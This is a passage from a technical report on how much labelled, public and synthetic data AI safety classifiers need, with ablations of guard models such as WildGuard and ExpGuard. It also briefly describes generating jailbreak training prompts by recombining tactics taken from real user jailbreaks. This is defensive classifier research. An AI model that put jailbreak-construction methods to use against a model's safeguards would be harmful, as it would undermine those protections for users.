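For an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, the later labels matter more than they appear to from the AUPRC. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 labelled prompts added 8 points of recall, and going from 1,000 to 5,082 added another 12. At the 0.1% limit, recall did not clearly improve between 50 and 2,000 prompts, but those results are noisy because 0.1% of the harmless test prompts is only four or five prompts.

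### Hate speech in five languages

The most careful curves come from the older field of hate speech detection. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers on 10 to 2,000 labelled tweets in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. It used twelve training-set sizes, with ten random samples at each, so chance affects its curves much less than the ToxicChat curves. It measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful tweets.

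The gains come early. A model pre-trained on Italian text scored 0.40 with 20 labelled tweets, 0.73 with 200 and 0.79 with 2,000. Röttger and colleagues fitted a simpler formula than the power law:

F1 = β₀ + β₁ · ln(n)

They describe the benefit of extra labels as falling exponentially, but under this formula the gain from one more label falls as β₁/n. The 2,000th label adds a hundredth as much as the 20th, and each doubling of the number of labels adds the same amount. The formula must fail for large enough n, because it would put F1 above 1. Over a limited range, it is hard to distinguish from a power law with a small exponent c.

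For models trained only on tweets in the target language, each doubling of the number of labelled tweets added between 2.0 and 6.0 points, depending on the dataset. Röttger and colleagues also tried a multilingual model first fine-tuned on 20,000 English posts. It started higher and gained less, between 1.1 and 2.7 points per doubling. With 100 Portuguese tweets, it did as well as a Portuguese-only model with 300. From about 200 tweets onwards, models with and without the English fine-tuning performed roughly equally well.

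Llama Guard fits this pattern, although its head start seems to have lasted much longer. Part of the reason may be that toxic examples are rarer in ToxicChat. About 84 of 200 Italian tweets were hateful, while finding that many toxic prompts in ToxicChat takes about 1,100 labels.

### Studies with a handful of examples

Some researchers report training good classifiers with far fewer labels. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) used prompt-tuning, which leaves a language model unchanged and trains a short sequence of vectors placed in front of its input. Training ten such vectors for Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model adjusts 81,920 numbers.

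The test data included dialogue datasets in which crowdworkers wrote offensive messages. In the hardest single-message set, they had to write offensive messages that an existing classifier would label safe. BERT, an older model, had an F1 of 0.67 on this set after training on 24,000 examples. PaLM scored 0.77 with 80 examples and 0.91 with 2,000. T5 XXL, with 11 billion parameters, also scored 0.91 with 2,000 examples but only 0.18 with 80. PaLM, the larger model, therefore needed much less data to become useful, though both models improved a lot with more.

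The gains were smaller on conversations in which people tried to lead a chatbot into offensive replies. When PaLM was given the last four messages, its F1 rose from 0.65 with 80 examples to 0.70 with 2,000. Those conversations are probably closer to what an operator has to classify than single messages written on request.

An operator that wanted to repeat the 80-example procedure on its own traffic would need about 580 labels and would also have to find 40 harmful conversations. For the dialogue tasks, Mozes and colleagues used 500 further labelled examples to decide when to stop training. They also drew half of each training set from the positive class, so the 80 examples included 40 offensive messages, which they could take from data that others had already labelled.

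*Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, 2023) considers an operator that adopts a new safety rule and has seen only five relevant examples. Its method finds the 100 examples most similar to those five in data labelled for existing rules, then prompt-tunes PaLM 62B on the combined set.

They tested it on Wikipedia comments with labels for toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting and identity-based abuse, holding out each type in turn as the new rule. The original classifier had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.78 on the held-out type. Ordinary fine-tuning on five examples made almost no difference. With the 100 similar examples, chosen by overlap in wording, the AUC rose to between 0.86 and 0.92. In a second task, on moral judgements, 100 examples chosen at random from the old rules gave little improvement,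 so the gain depended on the examples being similar. Adding more than 100 helped progressively less.

This is encouraging for an operator extending an existing classifier. But the rules in the test overlap heavily (the toxic and obscene labels have a correlation of 0.68), so the "new" rule was often mostly an old one. If a new form of harm were unlike anything in the existing data, as jailbreaks once were, the operator would have no similar examples to borrow.

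### Harmful examples run out first

The number of harmful examples in each of these label counts depends on how common harmful text is in the data. At ToxicChat's prevalence of 7.1%, 1,000 randomly chosen labels would include about 71 toxic prompts. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.09% of a random sample of OpenAI's production traffic, so 1,000 labels would include about one example. Collecting the 40 harmful examples used for an "80-example" classifier would take about 560 random labels at ToxicChat's rate and 44,000 at the self-harm rate.

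A simple calculation shows why the harmful examples limit what a classifier can learn. Suppose that it has to estimate how harmful and harmless messages differ on some feature, such as the use of role-play. If the feature varies equally within both groups, with variance σ², the variance of the estimated difference is

σ² · (1/h + 1/s)

where h is the number of harmful examples and s the number of safe ones. With 71 harmful and 929 safe examples, the bracket equals about 1/66. Another 1,000 safe examples would improve it only to about 1/68. Another 71 harmful ones would improve it to 1/123. A real classifier does more than compare averages, but the smaller group limits it in much the same way.

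The harmful examples also have to cover many kinds of harm. ToxicChat's training half has 384 toxic prompts, 113 of them jailbreaks. A 20% sample like the one used for Llama Guard therefore has about 23 jailbreaks and about 54 prompts covering all other kinds of harm combined. It might include two or three examples of some kinds and none of others.

Adding more randomly chosen examples can even make a classifier worse when few of them are hateful. Röttger and colleagues also tested their models on hand-written cases designed to probe particular weaknesses. In Hindi and Arabic, the two languages whose tweets had the lowest share of hate, models trained on more tweets did worse on these cases and increasingly labelled everything harmless, even though their scores on other tweets from the same datasets kept rising.

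Researchers who build small training sets usually avoid the problem by including similar numbers of safe and unsafe examples. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), on toxic slang in Chinese, describes a detector trained on 1,595 examples, of which 784 were unsafe. The choice of safe examples matters too. *SafetyPairs* (2025) reports that small image classifiers learned more from limited data when unsafe images were paired with safe versions that differed only in the feature that made the originals unsafe. Pairing harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones might also work for chat, but results on images are weak evidence for that.

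### Letting the classifier choose what to label

An operator can find harmful conversations faster by using the current classifier to choose which ones people label. Markov and colleagues tested this method, called active learning, on OpenAI's traffic.

They first score a large random pool of production texts with the latest model. Three methods then select texts in parallel. One picks texts at random, one picks from those that score above a threshold for some category of harm, and the third, uncertainty sampling, picks texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. They then weight each group by the square root of its size so that no single kind of source dominates the mixture, which means a group 100 times as large as another gets only 10 times the weight.

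They first trained a model on 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, they then scored 500,000 production texts, selected about 2,000 for labelling, added them to the training set and trained a new model. They ran the procedure once with active learning and once with random selection.

About 40% of the actively selected texts were harmful, against 3.4% of the random ones. To get the roughly 800 harmful texts that active learning found in each round, an operator sampling at random would have to label about 23,500. The enrichment was large in every category:

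| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Harmful texts per 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 against 511 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 10 against 198 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 against 128 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 3 against 62 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 against 37 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 1 against 13 |

After three rounds, the model trained on texts selected by active learning had a higher AUPRC than the one trained on randomly selected texts in all eight of OpenAI's categories. Markov and colleagues report improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories. The rates for the rarest categories are rough, because 0.09% of about 6,000 random texts is only five or six. If the 5,500 production texts used for scoring were also a random sample, they contained about five cases of self-harm, too few to measure a tenfold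 gain reliably. The evidence that active learning helps is still convincing, since a model trained on about 110 examples of self-harm ought to beat one trained on five.

The experiment compares equal numbers of labels, so it doesn't show whether actively chosen harmful texts improve a model more than the same number of randomly chosen ones would, or whether active learning works only because it finds more harmful texts. The distinction hardly matters for an operator's budget, because the cost comes from labelling.

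In other fields too, the usual argument for selecting examples is that accuracy improves slowly as more labels are added. In *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023) argue for choosing training images more carefully because models improve slowly, following a power law, when images are sampled uniformly. They add that active learning was still not widely used, partly because no single method had been shown to work across models and tasks.

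### What the classifier never asks about

Active learning may miss the kinds of harm that the classifier fails to detect, because the classifier helps to choose its own training data. Uncertainty sampling selects texts with scores near 0.5, but a harmful message that the model confidently classifies as harmless scores near 0. The model in the previous section that was trained on six outside datasets caught only 5.1% of ToxicChat's jailbreaks. If it gave most of the remaining jailbreaks very low scores, uncertainty sampling would have missed those too.

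*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) compared eight active learning strategies with random sampling. The target class made up around 1% of the data, and the initial training sets left out known subgroups of that class. On news articles, almost every strategy found the missing subgroup. On hate speech, the strategies based on uncertainty recovered less of the missing subgroups than random sampling did.

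Discriminative active learning, an alternative that selects texts unlike those already labelled, regardless of how the classifier scores them, did better. It recovered 55% of the missing subgroups without a significant loss of F1. Silcock and Löwe also found that overall scores did not show these differences, so an operator's F1 could improve while the classifier still failed to detect abuse of one religious group.

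This makes it risky to spend a whole labelling budget on borderline cases. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a blog summary of work at Google, describes a system that does roughly that. A language model labels a large pool of texts, a clustering step finds regions where the harmful and harmless labels overlap, and experts label only cases from those regions. The summary reports equal or better performance with up to 10,000 times less training data. Even if the figure holds for Google's task, experts would never see harmful texts that the model labels harmless outside those regions, so the system could not correct those errors.

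OpenAI's mixture of three methods is reasonable because its random portion can include harmful texts that the model misses. Random sampling gives only limited protection for rare categories, though. If a third of each 2,000-text batch were random, that third would contain a case of threatening hate in about one round out of five.

Some of the budget should also go to checking existing labels. With only 75 harmful examples, eight wrong labels would affect more than a tenth of them. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training data in two, trained a model on each part and used it to score the other. They flagged every text where the model's prediction differed from the human label and audited a random portion of those. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled all the flagged texts.

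### Why the test set has to be random

Conversations chosen by active learning are useful for training a classifier but unsuitable for testing it, partly because the selection raises the share of harmful texts, which raises precision. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 58% on OpenAI's random sample and about 96% on the actively selected one. An operator that relied on the second figure would expect one false alarm in every 25 flags, but would get about ten on traffic like the random sample.

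The selection also biases accuracy measurements made on the sample. Harmful messages with very low scores are rarely chosen, so few of them count as misses and the measured recall is too high. Uncertainty sampling picks the harmless messages that look most suspicious, so the measured false alarm rate is too high as well. The selected sample alone isn't enough to tell how large either error is.

If the operator records each text's chance of being selected, it can correct much of this by weighting. A text with a one in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 texts. This only works if every conversation had some chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores, and a single harmful text with a very large weight can swing the result. Setting aside a random sample for testing before selection begins is simpler and harder to get wrong.

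The drawback is that a random sample contains few harmful conversations, and recall depends on those alone. If a classifier catches a share p of h harmful test examples, the standard error of its recall is

√(p · (1 − p) / h)

The test half of ToxicChat has 362 toxic prompts. For a recall of 80%, the standard error is 2.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. The real interval is somewhat wider because some test prompts are near-copies of each other, and a classifier that catches one copy of a jailbreak will usually catch the rest.

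The next table gives the margin for other test set sizes and the number of random conversations an operator would have to label to build each set.

| Harmful test examples | Margin on a recall of 80% | Random labels at 7.1% prevalence | Random labels at 0.09% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 700 | 56,000 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 1,400 | 111,000 |
| 362 | ±4 points | 5,100 | 402,000 |
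| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 14,100 | 1.1 million |

At ToxicChat's prevalence, an operator that wants to measure its classifier's recall to within 4 points has to label as many conversations for testing as Lin and colleagues put into the training half. For something as rare as self-harm on OpenAI's traffic, a purely random test set would have to be too large for almost any operator to label, so the weighted method is the only practical choice despite its difficulties.

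Comparing two classifiers takes fewer labels than measuring either one, if both are tested on the same prompts, because only the prompts on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, of the 362 toxic prompts, a retrained classifier catches 15 that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one caught. Its recall is 2.8 points higher, with a margin of about 2.4 points, so the improvement is probably real even though each classifier's recall is uncertain by 4 points. An operator can use this comparison to decide when to stop labelling. If another 1,000 training labels change the results on only a few harmful test prompts, with as many newly missed as newly caught, any gain from those labels is too small for the test set to measure.

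## What do real conversations add to a large public or synthetic training set?

An operator with a few thousand labelled conversations can add tens of thousands of examples from public datasets and generate as many again with a language model. Real conversations might matter less in a training set that large. Three guard-model projects have published relevant ablations, in which they retrained their model with one part of the data removed, and OpenAI has compared several sources of data on its own traffic.

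### What WildGuard learned from

Despite its name, WildGuard learned mostly from generated text. The Allen Institute for AI trained it on 86,759 items, and the counts in *WildGuard* add up as follows:

| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated requests and jailbreaks, about half with replies | 71,879 | 82.8% |
| Generated examples of replies that are hard to classify | 3,501 | 4.0% |
| Prompts from annotator-written safety datasets | 9,491 | 10.9% |
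| Real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat | 1,888 | 2.2% |

GPT-4 wrote the direct harmful requests, on narrow topics within 13 types of harm. It also wrote harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about the safest way to strike a match. To make jailbreaks, the developers had GPT-4 extract tactics from real prompts in the LMSYS and WildChat collections, then rewrote generated requests using two to seven of those tactics. Real traffic therefore still influences the training data even without the 1,888 real prompts.

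Half of the real prompts are labelled harmful and half harmless. The labels come from OpenAI's moderation service, which missed almost nine in ten of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. This low recall is much less damaging here because the set contains equal numbers of flagged and unflagged prompts. If the service were as accurate on these prompts as on ToxicChat, about 6% of the 944 unflagged prompts (roughly 60) would be toxic, and about 150 of the 944 flagged prompts would be harmless. The more serious limitation is that the harmful half contains only the kinds of harm that the service detects.

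WildGuard's test set, WildGuardTest, has 1,725 generated exchanges that people labelled. It can test whether a classifier has learned the developers' idea of harm, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier handles real users.

### What happened without the real prompts

The developers removed each main source in turn and retrained the model. These are the F1 scores for classifying prompts:

| Training data | ToxicChat | OpenAI set | Aegis | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of five | WildGuardTest |
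|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| No real prompts | 60.5 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| No annotator-written prompts | 71.5 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| No generated jailbreaks | 71.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 86.7 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| No generated direct requests | 75.3 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 99.5 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 89.8 |

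Removing the real prompts lowered the average across five benchmarks by 2.2 points, about as much as removing any other source. Most of the loss was on ToxicChat, the only one of the five made of real chatbot prompts, which fell by 10.3 points. The OpenAI set fell by 2.3 points, and the other three changed little, with a loss of 0.2 on WildGuardTest.

The developers don't report repeated runs of each ablation, but they trained six different base models on the full data, and those scored between 70.8 and 73.8 on ToxicChat. The 10.3-point drop is much larger than that 3-point spread.

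The real prompts were also the only source whose removal lowered the ToxicChat score. Removing the annotator-written prompts did not lower it, even though they outnumber the real prompts five to one and include 6,000 ordinary requests that people wrote to an AI assistant. Removing the generated direct requests raised it by 4.5 points. About 72% of those items contain a harmful request, so training on them may have made the model too likely to flag ordinary users' prompts.

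Other measurements support that explanation. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the finished WildGuard on ToxicChat. It missed 8.8% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless ones. Because the test has 2,491 harmless prompts and only 362 toxic ones, WildGuard made about 240 false alarms and 32 misses. The false alarms are the main reason its F1 is only about 71.

The developers report only F1, so we don't know which kind of error increased when the real prompts were removed. If the whole loss came from false alarms, the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged would have risen from 9.7% to about 16%. If it came from misses, recall would have fallen from 91% to about 72%. The HarmBench score weakly suggests false alarms, because all 239 HarmBench prompts are harmful, so a model that flags more readily can only do better on it, and the score rose to 100. SimpleSafetyTests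 also contains only harmful prompts, so two of the five benchmarks cannot detect over-flagging, one of the main errors a classifier has to avoid on live traffic.

### Prompts from the same website

The ToxicChat result is harder to interpret because some of WildGuard's real training prompts could also be in the ToxicChat test. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat both come from the public Vicuna demo, and their collection periods overlap in April 2023. *WildGuard* describes a search for near-duplicates among its generated harmful prompts but apparently no comparison between its real prompts and ToxicChat, so the amount of overlap is unknown.

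A rough calculation suggests that shared individual prompts explain little of the loss. OpenAI's service flagged about 5% of the million LMSYS conversations, or 50,000. Even if all 944 harmful prompts came from that pool, they would be less than 2% of it. If the pool also contained all 362 toxic test prompts, a random draw of 944 would include about seven of them. Explaining the loss through misses alone would take about 68 shared prompts.

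Popular jailbreaks are a more plausible problem, since one copy in the training data can match many prompts in the test. But OpenAI's service often fails to flag a jailbreak that has no offensive words. If it missed one, WildGuard's developers would have labelled that copy harmless, which would lower the ToxicChat score instead of raising it.

Even if none of them are copies of test prompts, the LMSYS prompts come from the same website as the test, largely from the same kind of user and partly from the same weeks, so they are almost in-domain data for ToxicChat. The developers did not run an ablation that removed the LMSYS prompts and kept the WildChat ones, which could show how much of the 10 points depends on this similarity. The result is good evidence that a classifier benefits from conversations on the service where it will be used, but weaker evidence that real conversations help in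 general.

### A smaller loss with more real prompts

Choi and colleagues built their guard model, ExpGuard, for finance, medicine and law. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about each. Three other language models then assigned a category to every prompt, and the researchers kept only those on which at least two agreed. To these 19,907 specialist training examples they added 27,887 human-written ones from existing safety datasets and 8,859 real prompts, again from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat plus some jailbreaks that users had shared. They tested the model on six public benchmarks and on a specialist test of their own:

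| Training data | Average F1 on six public benchmarks | F1 on ExpGuard's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| No real prompts | 84.1 | 93.2 |
| No specialist examples | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| No human-written examples | 81.3 | 93.4 |

Removing the real prompts lowered ExpGuard's average score on six public benchmarks by 1.6 points. This result could be nearly the same as WildGuard's 11-point loss, although it looks much smaller and ExpGuard had nearly five times as many real prompts to lose. An average loss of 1.6 points over six benchmarks is 9.6 points in total. If all of it came from ToxicChat, ExpGuard's F1 there would have fallen from 74.7 to about 65. Choi and colleagues publish only the average for this ablation, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from ToxicChat.

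The loss may also be slightly smaller than in the published comparison, which uses the best of three runs of the full model. The three runs averaged 85.4 on the public benchmarks. Measured against that average, the loss is 1.3 points, which is still about three times the standard deviation between runs.

If ExpGuard's loss on ToxicChat was in fact smaller than WildGuard's, a simple explanation is that removing the portion labelled as real did not remove every real prompt. ExpGuard's human-written portion draws on a safety dataset that includes jailbreaks from real users.

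Of the 3,135 harmful real prompts in ExpGuard's dataset, about two thirds are sexual and 18% are hateful, while only 50 concern fraud or scams. Fraud is the largest category among the specialist examples, which GPT-4o wrote to order. Training on real traffic therefore prepares a classifier for what users commonly do, but gives it few examples of some serious kinds of harm. The same data suggests that the labels on WildGuard's real prompts may be less accurate than estimated above. Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to draw roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but the three language models put only 35% of the real prompts in a harmful category.

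WildGuard lost 0.2 points and ExpGuard lost 0.1 on their own test sets when trained without real prompts. These results don't measure how much accuracy the models would lose on live traffic, because the generated test prompts resemble the generated training data.

### Three sources tested on OpenAI's traffic

Markov and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on production traffic. They first trained a model on about 90,000 public examples, a mixture of academic datasets and web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. They trained a second model on the same data plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third with a further 60,000 labelled texts from production. The table has the AUPRC for each category, averaged over three runs:

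| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
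| Average | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The synthetic examples added 0.07 on average and the production examples 0.26. The training set also grew at each step, from 90,000 to 159,000 to 219,000 examples, so some of the improvement could come from size alone. But size can't explain why the production examples helped more, because fewer of them were added.

The comparison has other limits. Markov and colleagues always added production data last, so they could not measure how much the synthetic data would add to a model already trained on production data. The production labels follow OpenAI's policy, but many of the academic labels do not, so part of the gain probably comes from consistent labelling rules. The 60,000 production examples are also about twelve times the size of ToxicChat's training half, and far more than most operators could label.

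The number of harmful texts among them is also uncertain, because Markov and colleagues don't say how they selected the set. At the rates in OpenAI's active learning experiment, 60,000 actively selected texts would include about 1,100 cases of self-harm, while 60,000 randomly selected texts would include about 54. The self-harm scores are also imprecise, because the validation set may have contained only a handful of cases. Production data still clearly helped, improving the scores in all eight categories, and by more than 0.13 in six of them.

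### When OpenAI's synthetic data helped

The synthetic data helped most where the developers had a specific fault to correct. An earlier version of OpenAI's model had confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues therefore wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. A model must use both the insult and its target to classify both kinds of sentence correctly. Adding the 69,000 curated examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

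They also generated examples of harms that were too rare to find. For self-harm, they gave GPT-3 a list of randomly chosen details, such as the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and a word to include, and told it not to use the phrase "self-harm". For some rare categories, they showed GPT-3 real examples and then had people label its output. They report a worthwhile improvement from this but don't give a separate figure for it.

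In another experiment, Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate twice as many examples as their whole labelled training set contained, but training on them made the model worse. They took the labels from the instructions, so if they had asked GPT-3 for a harmful text, they counted the result as harmful without checking it. They suspect that wrong labels caused the decline, and they point out that most studies in which such data helped had very few real labels to begin with.

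Public data can hurt performance in the same way. Markov and colleagues found it useful for a first model but warn that academic datasets may make results worse once there are enough properly labelled examples. An operator with several thousand labels should therefore test whether its public data still helps.

### Learning from unlabelled traffic

A deployed chatbot produces far more conversations than anyone can label. Markov and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled production texts in domain-adversarial training, which discourages a classifier from relying on features that differ between its training data and production traffic.

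The model has three parts. A feature extractor turns each text into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses those numbers to predict harm. A third part, the critic, gives each list a score and tries to make the average score for training texts as different as possible from the average for production texts. The gap between the averages is

L_d = | mean critic score on training texts − mean critic score on production texts |

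The critic needs to know only where a text came from, so the production texts don't need labels. The extractor and classifier then train to minimise

L_c + λ · (the largest L_d that the critic can achieve)

where L_c is the ordinary classification error on labelled texts and λ is a small weight, here 0.01. The critic looks for any difference between the two sources, and the extractor learns to hide it while keeping what the classifier needs. Without a limit, the critic could widen the gap forever just by multiplying its scores, so Markov and colleagues kept each of its weights between −0.01 and 0.01. With that restriction, the largest gap approximates the Wasserstein distance (up to a scale factor), which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another.

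One example is the "#" that OpenAI's model mistook for a sign of hate. It helps a critic distinguish tweets from production text, so domain-adversarial training would push the extractor to ignore it, even though no annotator had labelled a harmless production text containing one.

The average AUPRC over the eight categories shows how the benefit changed as better data arrived:

| Labelled training data | Ordinary training | With 100,000 unlabelled production texts |
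|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Public, synthetic and production | 0.71 | 0.73 |

When the only labels were public, adding unlabelled traffic raised the average AUPRC by 0.15, twice as much as adding the 69,000 synthetic examples. This was slightly less than half the gain from the synthetic and labelled production data together. For self-harm, AUPRC rose from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the model had been trained on unlabelled traffic, the synthetic data added nothing on average, though it helped some categories and hurt others.

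The benefit shrank to 0.015 when production labels were available, and most of that came from graphic violence. The score for hate fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.818. The classifier learns directly from production labels which features indicate harm, so the indirect method has less to correct. Making the two sources look alike can also remove useful information. Markov and colleagues suspect that their model could not find one set of features that worked very well for both.

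Different rates of harmful text may also have been part of the problem. Harmful texts are common in training data and rare in production traffic, so the two sources should differ overall. Forcing them to match could make some harmful training examples resemble harmless production texts. An operator without labels would probably accept that risk for a gain of 0.15, but one with 60,000 labels has little reason to.

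### Synthetic data that teaches a policy

For Roblox, synthetic data did something that public data could not. The gaming company's guard model, described in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, has to enforce 25 categories of rules. Some cover familiar subjects such as hate speech and terrorism, but others forbid content that most chatbots allow, including discussion of political figures, requests for donations and attempts to direct users to other platforms.

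Roblox gave its policy document to a language model and had it write prompts designed to make a chatbot break each rule. Three other models wrote replies, and further models read each exchange and labelled it under the policy. This produced 173,831 examples, to which the company added 210,402 from public datasets. For the ablation, Roblox trained the same model on the public examples alone:

| Benchmark | With synthetic data | Without |
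|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own test | 79.6 | 20.3 |
| OpenAI set | 70.3 | 49.2 |
| WildGuardTest replies | 80.6 | 68.3 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| ToxicChat | 79.1 | 74.8 |

The model trained without synthetic data scored an F1 of 20.3 on Roblox's test, which is very low. About 31% of the test's 2,872 exchanges break a rule, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 47. The model caught at most about 15% of the violations, unless its flags were right less often than random flags would be.

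Unfamiliar rules can't be the whole explanation for the low score. Real-world sensitive events, political figures and directing users elsewhere make up 27% of the violations, while more than half fall under headings that public datasets also cover, such as illegal goods, sexual content, terrorism and hate. Roblox may interpret those headings more strictly because many of its users are young. The model may also have had trouble following instructions, since it gave no usable answers on HarmBench and Roblox could not score it there. But several finished guard models also did badly on Roblox's test (WildGuard scored 15.1), so the low score isn't due only to the reduced model.

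Whatever the mix of causes, the synthetic data clearly taught the model a policy that the public data did not contain. This is compatible with OpenAI's failure with bulk generation. OpenAI already had a large set of good labels for its own policy, and it assumed that each generated text matched its instructions. Roblox had no such set, and it used language models to check the finished exchanges. Those checks were imperfect. GPT-4o, which Roblox used as a reference for its labelling models, had an F1 of 85.6 against human experts.

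The test also contains no real traffic, because Roblox's staff wrote it by attacking a language model. The synthetic training prompts are attacks too, so a model could learn the rules from them and still misclassify players' ordinary messages. On ToxicChat, where the language is real but Roblox's special rules do not apply, the synthetic data added only 4.3 points.

Roblox presents ToxicChat as an out-of-domain test, but its model may have been trained on prompts from the website where ToxicChat was collected. The public portion of its training data includes all 48,783 of WildGuard's standalone prompts, including the 1,888 real ones. Both versions in the ablation were trained on these prompts, so 74.8 is not the score of a model that learned only from curated data.

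### How much of the mixture should be real?

Nobody appears to have varied the proportion of real conversations in a guard model's training set step by step. The closest experiment was on fact-checking and answering questions from evidence. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human-written training examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets. Replacing up to 90% of them made little difference, but replacing the last 10% severely reduced performance. Adding as few as 125 human-written examples improved models trained on only synthetic data, and matching that gain with more synthetic data took about ten times as many examples.

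WildGuard loosely fits this pattern. Its ToxicChat score fell by 10 points when its training set went from 2.2% real prompts to none. But the pattern comes from other tasks, and ToxicChat came from the same website as some of WildGuard's real prompts.

The figure of 125 also doesn't apply directly to safety, because only about nine of 125 randomly chosen conversations would be toxic at ToxicChat's prevalence.

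If the ten-to-one ratio held for safety data, it would suggest when generating examples is worthwhile. Suppose generating and checking one synthetic example takes as much work as labelling one conversation, so that ten synthetic examples take the work of ten labels. Finding a harmless real example takes about one label, so there is no reason to generate harmless text that users already supply. Finding a harmful one takes about 14 labels with random sampling at ToxicChat's rate, which is slightly more work than generating ten synthetic examples. With active learning at OpenAI's 40% rate, it takes only two or three labels, so using real examples is less work. For self-harm, even active learning needs about 54 labels per case, so generating examples is much less work. If generated examples need no human check, generating them becomes worthwhile at a much lower number of labels per real example.

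Synthetic data may also be the better purchase for an operator with a very small budget. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. Developers use such data to train chatbots to give better answers. Synthetic data was ahead at low spending. As spending rose, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation. The result changed little when the assumed price of a human example varied from $1.00 to $1.60. Judging which of two answers is better is a different task from spotting harm, so the study supports the general idea of starting with synthetic data but does not show at what budget human data would catch up for a safety classifier.

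An operator short of harmful conversations might take its harmless examples from real traffic and generate all the harmful ones, which is risky at any ratio. A classifier could then score well by learning to recognise generated text, but it would flag almost nothing on live traffic, where people write nearly everything. WildGuard's training set includes both harmful and harmless examples from each source, which removes most of that shortcut. An operator that generates harmful messages should also generate harmless ones in a similar style and keep every harmful conversation it finds in its own traffic.

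## How much can be recovered without training, by changing the threshold or the written policy?

When an operator fine-tunes a classifier on its own conversations, the classifier learns how people talk to that chatbot, what the labelling policy counts as harmful and how high a score should be before it flags a message. The last two do not always require training. An operator can change the threshold of an existing classifier, and many newer guard models accept a written policy as input with each message. If those two steps recover most of the lost accuracy, the operator has much less reason to pay for thousands of labels.

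### One moderation service at two thresholds

OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category of harm and a yes-or-no decision. Lin and colleagues used the decision, which gave the F1 of 20.6 on ToxicChat. In January 2024 LMSYS tested the service again with a threshold of 0.02 and got an F1 of 61.4:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, 2023, default decision | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
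| OpenAI moderation, January 2024, threshold 0.02 | 54.8 | 69.9 | 61.4 |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large, trained on ToxicChat | 79.8 | 84.8 | 82.2 |

The second row is two thirds of the way from the first to the third, but the new threshold may not explain the whole gain, because OpenAI had also updated the service and LMSYS used a revised release of the labels. In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai forbids its library of guard models from ranking scores from the two ToxicChat releases together, or F1 scores at a fixed threshold alongside F1 scores at the best threshold. LMSYS does not explain how it chose the threshold of 0.02. If it tried several values on the test set and kept the best, the score of 61.4 is slightly too high.

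The AUPRC gives a rough check on how much the threshold can explain. Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.588 for the service on ToxicChat in December 2023, before the January update. If a classifier's F1 is never higher than F at any threshold, its precision at recall R is at most F · R / (2R − F), or 1 if that is smaller. The area under this limit is

largest possible AUPRC = F + (F²/2) · ln((2 − F)/F)

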